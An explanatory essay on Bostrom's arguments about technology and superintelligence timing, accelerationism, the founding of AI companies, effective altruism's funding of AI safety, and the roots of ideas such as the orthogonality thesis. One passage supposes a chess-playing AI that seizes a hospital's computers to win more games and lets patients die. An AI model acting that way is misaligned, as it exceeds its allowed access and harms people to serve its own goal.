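Bostrom avoids calling the growth of technology "progress" because the word implies that things are getting better. In 2013 he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball would be a discovery that lets almost anyone cause enormous destruction, with no good defence against it. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball, but making one takes material that is rare and expensive to produce. If humanity draws a black ball before it can coordinate worldwide, civilisation may not last. Bostrom thinks a mature civilisation could do an enormous amount of good, but he doesn't think every step towards it is an improvement.

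Bostrom still thinks humanity has to keep going, and compares it to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could save fuel by hovering, but it would crash when the fuel ran out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape into space. The analogy assumes that the rocket can't land. People who want a modest, stable society would say that they want to land. Bostrom would presumably reply that wind and weather eventually destroy a rocket on the ground too.

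In his 2002 paper, Bostrom says we shouldn't blame technology for existential risks, because failing to develop a technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, which he calls "technological arrest". Without technology, he says, our chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil". This is true only because he defines existential risk to include more than extinction. If we count extinction alone, people without advanced technology could expect to survive for about a million years at Ord's estimate of natural risk, which is one in ten thousand per century.

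Another oddity of the 2002 entry for technological arrest is that it describes a world in which becoming posthuman is so difficult that we never manage it. If it was always too difficult, it is hard to see what potential we lost. Technological maturity, the 2013 replacement, avoids this problem because it covers only what is feasible. Bostrom says in a note that a society that could quickly build superintelligence but decided against it could still count as mature.

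Grba complains that the definition puts a nuclear holocaust in the same category as a sustainable and fair world without major technological progress. Bostrom's partial answer is that calling something an existential catastrophe doesn't by itself make it bad. In his 2013 paper he says its badness is "on no account a conceptual truth". But then the 2002 argument fails too, because the label can't show that technological arrest is something to fear without a separate argument about what people would miss.

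### Slowing some technologies and hastening others

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He started from the view that bans probably cannot stop a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and some technologies need no rare materials or large factories that inspectors could find.

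A ban can sometimes work well enough even if some people break it. If a few factories go on making chemicals that destroy ozone, most of the ozone layer survives. But a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. If 200 countries sign a ban and each has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent, assuming their decisions are independent.

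Bostrom concluded that we can influence the order in which technologies arrive more than whether they arrive. He wanted defences against nanobots in place before many countries could make nanobots. In biology, he would speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He also favoured information technology, the enhancement of human intelligence, and surveillance, which would make rules easier to enforce.

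Bostrom then put superintelligence among the technologies to hasten. He granted that it has its own dangers, but thought we would have to face them eventually. A superintelligence could advise on policy and help people quickly develop defences against nanobots, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he saw was if we wanted to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

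Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of destroying us if it comes first, but only a 5 per cent chance if a superintelligence is already there to help. Suppose also that superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of destroying us whenever it comes. If we build superintelligence first, our chance of surviving both is 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56 per cent.

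The weak point is the assumption that superintelligence will be equally dangerous whenever it comes. If the extra time lets researchers cut that danger to 10 per cent, then developing nanotechnology first gives a 0.80 × 0.90, or 72 per cent, chance of surviving both, and is the better order. Bostrom's remark that we will have to face the dangers eventually doesn't show that they will be equally large at every date. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he gave more weight to the extra time that a later arrival leaves for working out how to control the machine.

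The 2002 paper also describes a case in which reordering isn't enough. A laboratory has built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, others will soon follow, and plans for destructive nanobots are already on the internet. Bostrom thinks responsible countries should then restrict and monitor the use of assemblers until defences exist. They should pressure countries that refuse to join and, if that fails, use force, perhaps compensating the people affected. So someone who doubts that ordinary bans work may end up supporting much harsher ones. In 2013 he warned that speculative talk of risk could serve as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties.

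### How long should people now alive wait?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch a superintelligence if we count only the interests of people who already exist. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence might find cures for ageing and disease.

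In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent. Life expectancy alone is a poor guide to such gambles, since at a risk of 96 per cent the model still favours a launch that will almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom also tries models in which each extra year of life matters less than the one before, and these favour more caution.

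We could also wait while researchers make the machine safer. In the table, which uses Bostrom's two life expectancies, the machine starts with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Delay that gives the longest life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None |
| 10 per cent | About 9 years |
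| 90 per cent | About 20 months |

Roughly one person in forty dies during each year of waiting. When research is very slow, waiting improves safety too little to make up for those deaths. When it is very fast, the machine soon becomes so safe that waiting longer would lose more lives than it saved. The longest delays are justified when research moves at a speed between these extremes.

The result depends heavily on whose lives are counted. With these life expectancies, raising the chance of survival from 99 to 100 per cent justifies a delay of about five months. When Bostrom counted all future generations in 2003, the same improvement justified a delay of ten million years. People who accept the total view therefore have a much stronger reason to slow down than people who care only about those now alive, although critics often blame the total view for the hurry.

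Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until people can build a superintelligence, then perhaps pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. Researchers could learn more then because they would have the real system to test, and they could use its abilities in their safety work. An earlier pause might use up public patience before that patience was needed. Some pauses might drive the work into secret or military projects, or let computer hardware improve until AI advances explosively when the pause ends. The authorities that enforce a pause might also turn oppressive or never lift it.

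Bostrom says his models don't show that any particular policy is right, and they leave out future generations. But Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, called the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65. In Bostrom's models, older people generally have more reason than younger ones to want an early launch.

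### Do warnings help to sell the technology?

Gleiberman argues that much of this debate rests on the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. If it is coming whatever we do, there is no point in asking whether to build it, only how to build it safely. She quotes a 2018 interview in which Bostrom said that superintelligence will arrive unless some cataclysm destroys us first. She finds this hard to reconcile with his fear that it might never arrive. In a 2015 interview, he said that would be "a huge tragedy".

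This objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's 2009 conjecture, which holds only if research continues, so he can consistently fear that research will stop. But in the 2018 interview he left out the possibility that people might choose not to build superintelligence, and a reader who knew only the interview would think they had no choice. Gleiberman also says that the idea of technological maturity treats inventions as a finite shopping list for humanity to tick off. The conjecture doesn't need such a list, because it concerns basic capabilities that people might obtain through many different inventions. However, Bostrom doesn't explain how to decide which capabilities are "important", and the conjecture depends on this.

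She argues that people who took up Bostrom's ideas also help to promote the technology when they talk about safety. She quotes Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky and wrote in 2018 that never building artificial general intelligence would be a tragedy comparable "on an astronomical scale" to the technology wiping us out.

In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. The book is difficult to explain as promotion, because nobody trying to sell a product would ask every government to forbid it. But Soares may not have changed his mind about the goal. Bostrom notes that although Soares and Yudkowsky propose a treaty of unlimited duration, they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically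 engineered geniuses.

Gleiberman also draws on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who in 2007 criticised what he called speculative ethics. A writer describes what would happen if a technology arrived, then says what we must do now, as though its arrival were certain. Policymakers then spend time and money on an imagined problem instead of a real one. Gleiberman applies this criticism to a 2003 paper in which Bostrom wrote that there was no warrant for dismissing the possibility of greater-than-human machine intelligence within fifty years. In her account, he wants us to plan as if it will happen.

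The sentence she quotes is only a call for "serious attention" to a possibility, which people also give to the possibility of a fire when they buy insurance. But Nordmann's complaint applies to the nanobots at the top of Bostrom's 2002 list, since nobody has built anything like them more than twenty years later. Bostrom argued for worrying about superintelligence in much the same way, and large companies are now trying to build it. We can't tell from this form of argument alone which speculations will turn out to matter, so we need separate evidence about what engineers can do.

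### Building it first

Several people who took the danger seriously set out to build the technology. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Google bought the company in 2014.

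In a May 2015 email that became public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Later that year, Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers at the frontier who care about safety.

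This is the argument about inevitability that Gleiberman describes, and here it had large practical effects. It is also partly self-fulfilling. Altman wanted a rival to Google, and Anthropic's founders then created a rival to OpenAI. Each new company could reasonably say that the others would carry on without it, but it also gave them more reason to hurry. The founders probably had other motives, such as scientific curiosity, ambition and money, and nobody can say how much each mattered.

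The strategy makes most sense if a careful company gets far enough ahead to slow down at the dangerous moment. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a small number of months. If he is right, being at the frontier gives a company little time to be careful.

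Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the development of AI is inevitable. They think governments can stop it by treaty, and that disaster is almost certain otherwise. In 2026 some AI company staff also called for a halt or a slowdown. They can consistently want this while working at such a company, because they may believe that it would be useless for one company to stop alone but best if all of them stopped together.

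### The accelerationists

Other technologists share the hope but reject the caution. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called a form of murder. He listed existential risk among the ideas he called the enemy. He also thought the Earth could easily support 50 billion people, with many more to come as we settle other planets, a vision similar to those in *Extropy* magazine.

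Andreessen's argument about lost lives resembles the one Bostrom made in 2026, except that Andreessen gives almost no weight to the chance that AI will kill everyone. If that chance is close to zero, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is usually now, so on this point the two men disagree mainly about how large the chance is.

The disagreement with "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is more fundamental. This online movement began in 2022, and its name plays on effective altruism. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The founders claim that the laws of thermodynamics favour forms of life and intelligence that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this process along. They profess no particular loyalty to biological life. Someone who accepts this need not see it as a loss if machines replace us. But even if physics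 does favour some outcome, that doesn't make the outcome good.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes a position between the two camps. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and better computer security, without giving a central authority too much power. His proposal resembles Bostrom's from 2002, although Bostrom was more willing to rely on surveillance and a powerful coalition of states.

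Bostrom, the founders of the AI companies, Yudkowsky and Soares, and the accelerationists all think that superintelligence is possible and could bring enormous benefits. They disagree about how likely it is to kill us, and about whether anyone can stop its development without doing more harm than good. Someone who thinks the danger is small will want to build it quickly. Someone who thinks the danger is large may start a company to build it carefully if they expect others to build it anyway, or will call for a treaty if they think governments can prevent it. The moral importance of the far future doesn't settle which of them is right, though it does make a long delay seem a minor loss. Gleiberman suggests that society might decide not to build such machines, but hardly anyone in these camps thinks it should rule them out permanently.

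## How did effective altruism make AI risk a cause with money and careers?

In the early 2000s, the people who worried about superintelligence had some mailing lists, a few researchers and very little money. Effective altruism, a movement that grew out of an argument about famine, later brought them funding from a billionaire's foundation and a steady supply of recruits.

### From distant strangers to distant generations

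By 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned about nine million people from East Bengal into refugees. Peter Singer responded with an essay, "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", published in 1972. He argued that someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though it will ruin their shoes. More generally, if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Singer held that it makes no difference whether the child is in front of us or in Bengal, because on any principle of impartiality "we cannot discriminate against someone merely because he is far away from us".

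Two groups began to put something like this into practice in 2007, as Gleiberman (2023) describes in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*. In New York, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell to compare charities by how many lives they save or improve per dollar. In Oxford, Ord announced the idea of Giving What We Can on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, two years before he and MacAskill formally launched it. Members promised to give at least a tenth of their income to whichever organisations could best use it to fight poverty in developing countries.

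Singer's argument that distance doesn't weaken our duties to others extends easily to distance in time. If I bury poison that will leak in 500 years, I can't excuse myself by saying that the children it kills haven't been born yet. Extinction is a harder case, because the future generations it prevents would never exist to be harmed. Treating their absence like a child's drowning requires a further premise, such as the total view, which holds that adding happy lives makes the world better.

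Effective altruists didn't always mention this premise when they introduced the idea to newcomers. In a 2020 text that Gleiberman quotes, the Centre for Effective Altruism explained that concern for the long term extends to people separated from us by time. It added that most people who will ever exist will live in the future, although an extinction risk puts their existence in doubt.

Nick Beckstead, who had co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010, argued the point at length in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He held that what matters most, in expectation, is the general path of our descendants' development over millions of years or more. In a passage that critics often quote, he suggested that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things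 being equal, because richer countries innovate more and so affect the future more. Other things aren't equal, since saving a life in a rich country costs far more. Still, his reasoning weighed against Singer's use of impartiality to argue for sending money to the poor.

### Utilitarians, rationalists and a name

Many early members met online, on Felicifia, LessWrong and GiveWell's blog. In 2006 Brian Tomasik, a regular on Felicifia, published an essay arguing that activists should consider making lots of money. This became known as earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job, perhaps in a bank, and donating much of the salary. In 2011 MacAskill and another Oxford student, Ben Todd, founded a careers organisation around the idea. They called it 80,000 Hours, after the number of hours in a typical working life.

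By the end of that year the Oxford groups also needed a name for the charity that would run them both. MacAskill recalled that members had been jokingly calling themselves "super-hardcore do-gooders". They voted on more serious suggestions, some containing the words "rational" or "utilitarian", and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. They had meant to name only an organisation, but people soon used "effective altruism" for the whole movement. The name helped newcomers to join without first taking a position on utilitarianism or anything discussed on LessWrong.

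### Ord's one in ten

Ord had known Bostrom since 2003. He says in the acknowledgements of *The Precipice* that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met. The book came out in 2020, and its estimates gave effective altruists a ranking of dangers that they could use to set priorities.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|
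| AI whose goals don't match ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen results of human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |

Ord has explained the figure for AI in two steps. He thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, an 80 per cent chance that we survive the transition in charge of our own future. That leaves a 10 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.2) that we lose control. Surveys of AI researchers gave some support for the first number, but the second was his own judgement. Like Bostrom's 25 per cent, the result includes outcomes other than extinction.

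He also warned that his figures might easily be wrong by a factor of three. He assumed that humanity would respond to the dangers, and without a serious response he put the total risk at about one in three rather than one in six. For someone deciding what to work on, the ranking mattered more than the exact numbers. Even if AI were a third as dangerous as Ord thought and nuclear war three times as dangerous, AI would still be about eleven times as dangerous as nuclear war.

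MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, written for a general audience, followed in August 2022. In it he defended a milder claim than strong longtermism: future people matter, there could be very many of them, and we can affect how well their lives go. AI was among his main examples, partly because it could let whoever controls it lock in their own values forever.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

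Effective altruists usually compare causes by how big a problem is, how much others are already doing about it, and how much difference extra effort would make. The movement's largest funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), uses this test. Coefficient Giving (2025) defines importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness as how much philanthropic money it already attracts, and tractability as how much further progress such money could buy.

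People in the movement often write the test as a multiplication:

good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving 1 per cent of the problem) × (per cent of the problem solved by a 1 per cent increase in resources) × (per cent increase in resources per extra dollar).

The terms measure scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order.

Lead poisoning is a fairly easy case. It causes around a million deaths a year, about as many as malaria, but before 2024 philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1 per cent of the funding for malaria. There was also evidence that action works. After researchers found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh and the food authority intervened, lead levels in people's blood fell by roughly 30 per cent, according to a follow-up study.

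Cost per life saved is harder to estimate for AI risk, because there are no follow-up studies. Suppose, for illustration, that Ord's one in ten is the chance that everyone now alive will die, which makes 800 million expected deaths. Suppose also that the whole field has $10 million, and that doubling this would remove 1 per cent of the risk. An extra $1 million then removes 0.1 per cent of the risk and saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1.25 each. If the field already has $1 billion, the same donation saves 8,000 lives, at $125 each. If doubling that billion would remove only 0.01 per cent of the risk, the cost rises to $12,500 per life, and malaria nets save lives for less. This calculation leaves out future generations, and including them, as the total view does, would favour AI more.

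The numbers for tractability are made up, as were most of those people used in practice. Neglect is easier to measure, but a cause may attract little money either because few people have noticed it or because those who looked into it found nothing useful to do.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about AI when the foundation began funding the subject in 2015. AI was certainly neglected, but the grants felt "highly speculative", and the field lacked both talented people and a clear strategy. By early 2025, AI risk had become less neglected and more tractable. Berger writes that more capable AI systems had made safety experiments easier, and that the main shortages were of money and staff.

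### Following the money

GiveWell became known for recommending charities with strong evidence behind them. In September 2011 it started GiveWell Labs to look for riskier opportunities with a small chance of enormous success. The money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became independent in 2017. Its staff called the approach "hits-based giving", and it suited AI risk because nobody could test work in that area with the kind of trial used for malaria nets.

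Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016. It gave $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and in 2017 it granted $30 million to OpenAI, then still a non-profit. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Gleiberman considers this grant a failure on its own terms, because OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT and set off a race to build larger models. She also points to Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley researcher whom the foundation supported under the heading of AI safety, and who later co-founded a company that makes robots for warehouses. These cases show that a label such as "safety" is a poor guide to what a recipient will eventually build. But OpenAI might have developed just as quickly without the money, since it soon raised far larger sums from investors.

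Even then, AI took a small part of the movement's funding. In *How are resources in EA allocated across issues?*, published on the 80,000 Hours website, Todd (2021) gave "extremely rough estimates" that 44 per cent of funding in 2019 went to global health, 13 per cent to farm animals, and 10 per cent each to biosecurity and AI. AI had a larger share of the movement's workers than of its money. A commenter on the forum version of the article later pointed to figures updated for 2023 and thought they showed that global health was still central to the funding.

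For most of 2022 the movement seemed to have a second very rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried. MacAskill had met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a physics student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interested in animal welfare, and had persuaded him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried went on to found the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in February 2022 his foundation opened the Future Fund for longtermist projects. The fund, which Beckstead ran and MacAskill advised, committed roughly $160 million within months.

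That September, a pseudonymous critic warned that relying on people like Bankman-Fried created conflicts of interest, and that an attack on his image could damage the whole movement. Carmichael (2023) quotes the warning in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*. FTX went bankrupt two months later, and the Future Fund closed. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. Organisations that had planned around his money had to find other funders or shrink, and some had to return grants. Work on AI risk continued because Open Philanthropy's money didn't come from cryptocurrency.

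Its spending has since risen quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, about a third of everything it gave that year. In March 2026 Berger wrote that AI giving might not increase dramatically over the year, but by September the foundation was on track to commit more than $1 billion, and had committed $352 million in August alone. One grant of $160 million, for a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, was nearly as large as the foundation's AI total for 2024.

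The foundation gives two main reasons for hurrying. Its leaders now think AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and they expect a wave of new donors, so they want organisations to grow before that money comes. The second reason involves some risk, since if a field grows mainly because money is available, its managers may find it hard to tell good projects from weak ones with good applications.

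### Careers and the community behind them

By the early 2020s, 80,000 Hours had stopped promoting earning to give and recommended direct work, with AI research and AI policy near the top of its list. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on AI. A student could learn about AI risk in a university group, read *Superintelligence*, take a course, get individual career advice and then apply for a training programme. Open Philanthropy often paid for every stage.

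The best-known programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), was a side project of some Stanford students when the foundation gave it $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five members. It now takes several cohorts a year, each of about 100 people, and accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. It reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Many alumni work for the companies that build the most powerful AI. Berger says the foundation now competes with those companies for staff, because some candidates think a safety job at one of them would do about as much good as making grants, and such a job could pay millions of dollars a year.

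In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how this community sustains itself. They treat effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk as overlapping groups that have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. To support this, they traced the origins of the group's main ideas and examined four ways members develop and spread them: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

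They found that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon gives students a reason to change careers, and some of those students then write the papers and forecasts that persuade the next group. Prizes can also bring in people from outside. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its estimates about AI. As members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, they bring the community's assumptions with them. At a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed said the community has its "own terminology, source texts, and knowledge claims".

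This explains how an idea can spread and survive criticism, whether or not it is true. Cancer researchers also have their own vocabulary, journals and prizes, and train the people who will later review their work. Showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require comparing it with other fields, and Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave the neighbouring community of AI ethics mostly aside. Treating the whole field as a single community also makes it harder to see disagreements within it, such as the one between Anthropic's founders and the people who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, who share many of the same source texts.

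A more specific worry is who checks the work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that by building their own intellectual world, AI safety researchers avoided some of academia's burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths. If the same few funders pay for the forum, the training programme and the laboratory, a young researcher who decides that the danger is small may have trouble funding their next project.

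### Was poverty a Trojan horse?

Gleiberman thinks the movement was concerned with AI from the start. In her view, effective altruism was a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. Its leaders told the public about malaria nets, then led the most committed recruits by small steps towards an interest in superintelligence and settling space. They could do this because phrases such as "doing good" fit either project. Impartiality, for instance, meant caring about people in other countries when leaders spoke to newcomers, and about people millions of years from now when they spoke to one another.

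Participants describe changing their minds. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that the idea of helping future strangers "initially left me cold", and that he took a long time to accept longtermism. Berger, who spent most of his career at the foundation on global health, says he was at first sceptical that the work on AI was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Progress in AI didn't slow down, though he half expected it to year after year.

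To test the usual history, Gleiberman followed the movement's online discussions for four years and analysed 4,836 documents, including posts from Felicifia and LessWrong. She found that Ord was working with Bostrom by 2004, and that Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he came up with Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped make its first logo. In 2007 Carl Shulman, later an influential adviser in the movement, set out a programme on Felicifia that she considers virtually identical to today's longtermism. In 2012, ten years before *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote approvingly that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animals and are often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk.

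These posts are strong evidence against the story that effective altruists discovered AI only after years of buying malaria nets. They also make MacAskill's account of his slow conversion look incomplete. But they don't show that the malaria work was a cover for an interest in AI. His 2012 remark could describe a plan to lead recruits toward AI, or what he had seen happen to people who heard the arguments. He also made the remark on a public website.

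There is better evidence that some leaders put poverty forward because it was easier to sell. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving, wrote in 2018 that the group prioritised long-term causes but that "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Beckstead presented himself to journalists as a campaigner against poverty while he was writing about the far future. Singer, whose name did more than anyone's to attract donors, apparently took his younger colleagues' interest in AI for a thought experiment. He has expressed growing alarm about it since 2019.

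Gleiberman chose not to interview members because she expected them to be less candid with her than with one another. That is reasonable, but old posts rarely record why someone did something. She does not doubt that members sincerely believe they are doing good. This is compatible with her thesis, since people can sincerely believe in a cause and still hide it from donors.

Karnofsky doesn't fit the thesis well. In May 2012 he explained in a long LessWrong post why GiveWell would not recommend donations to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He found its main arguments unconvincing and doubted that the organisation was suited to its mission. Four years later Karnofsky, who directed most of the money, made AI a priority for Open Philanthropy and published an essay on how he had changed his mind. Living and working among people who worried about AI may have influenced him as much as their arguments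 did, but he wasn't hiding a plan.

Surveys of members are harder to interpret. Global poverty was the clear favourite in the early ones. By 2022, respondents rated global poverty and AI risk highest, and ratings for AI had been rising for several years. Persuasion could explain the rise, but so could the departure of people who disagreed, and Gleiberman thinks many of them left after 2018. In a group of 100 people where 60 prioritise poverty and 20 prioritise AI, the loss of 30 poverty supporters would raise support for AI from 20 to 29 per cent without anybody changing their mind. When asked directly in the 2019 survey, many members said they had switched causes since joining, most often from poverty towards the long-term future. So at least some of the shift came from people changing their minds, though the survey couldn't reach those who had already left.

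Spending is the clearest test of whether global health was a disguise for work on AI, because a disguise should cost little. In 2019 the movement spent more than four times as much on global health as on AI. The foundation estimates that its health grants have saved over 100,000 lives. Commenters on *EA is underfunding animal advocacy*, a forum post comparing budgets with surveys, noted that AI received a smaller share of the money than members wanted, and global health a much larger one. One suggested that the people who answer such surveys are not the people who control the money. AI spending rose sharply only after systems such as ChatGPT had made the subject hard to ignore, as one would expect if Berger's account is right.

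The foundation has also kept funding health since then. It gave $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations between 2023 and 2025. GiveWell didn't expect the support to continue after that, but Coefficient Giving renewed it with $175 million for 2026. That is less than a fifth of what it expects to commit to AI in the same year, but it is still a large sum, which suggests that the spending on malaria nets and vaccines wasn't only meant to attract recruits.

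## Which concepts in AI safety research come from these movements?

The people whom effective altruists trained and funded to work on AI safety learned ideas that were mostly older than effective altruism. Six of these ideas did a lot to shape the field: the intelligence explosion, the machine that maximises expected utility, the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, the paperclip maximiser and coherent extrapolated volition. Some began in mathematics and economics, others on transhumanist mailing lists.

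### The intelligence explosion

Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, introduced the term "intelligence explosion" for the process in which machines design ever better machines. Most of the paper is about how brains might store memories and meanings. Good first presented the intelligence explosion as a reason to build an ultraintelligent machine early, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on doing so.

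Transhumanists kept the argument and considered how fast the change might happen. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom wrote that the last step, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might take days rather than years. He cited Vinge and a discussion in *Extropy Online*. Ten years later, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* started from Good's paragraph and examined how much a machine's intelligence would grow when the machine used it to improve itself.

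Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines' ability levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. If every gain is 10 per cent instead, fifty rounds multiply ability by more than a hundred. We can't tell from Good's argument which of these to expect, or how long each round would take.

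### Utility without utilitarianism

In 1944 John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about consistent choice. Suppose a person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings meet a few conditions, such as that if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The theorem shows that we can then give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

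In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) explained how inconsistent preferences can waste money. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could pay for one trip after another and end up where they started. Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite its own code would look for and remove such weaknesses until it behaved like the perfectly rational agent of economics. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was less sure, because an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs, and fixing them takes effort.

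The idea of a maximiser therefore came from economics, and it reached AI research through ordinary textbooks as well as through futurists. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard textbook since 1995, presents AI as the design of rational agents. Rationalists added a forecast that advanced AI would fit this description closely, though the theorem can't show that anyone will build such a machine. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from Yudkowsky's institute, specifies that it means a future machine with a utility function over states of the world, rather than the learning systems of its day, which only try to maximise a reward signal.

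A machine that maximises expected utility need not be a utilitarian, though people often assume it must be, because its utility need not measure anyone's welfare. For example, a chess robot's utility could be the number of games it wins.

| Plan | Games won | Expected utility | Patients who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play on its own computer | 10 for certain | 10 | 0 |
| Take over a hospital's computers | 30 or none, equally likely | 15 | 5 |

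The robot takes over the hospital's computers. Its choice is consistent with the theorem because its utility function doesn't include the last column. A utilitarian would add up everyone's well-being and leave the hospital alone.

The word "utility" adds to the confusion because Bentham used it for a tendency to produce happiness, whereas in the theorem it is only a number that represents choices. The number has no fixed unit, so multiplying all the robot's utilities by 100 doesn't change its choices. Anyone who wants to aggregate preferences therefore has to decide how to compare different agents' utilities before adding them together.

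### Any goal, similar methods

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence could work out what is right, as Yudkowsky once expected it to, and still not act accordingly. Bostrom named the thesis and gave the first careful statement of it in 2012, though he had already written in 2003 that artificial minds need not share human motives.

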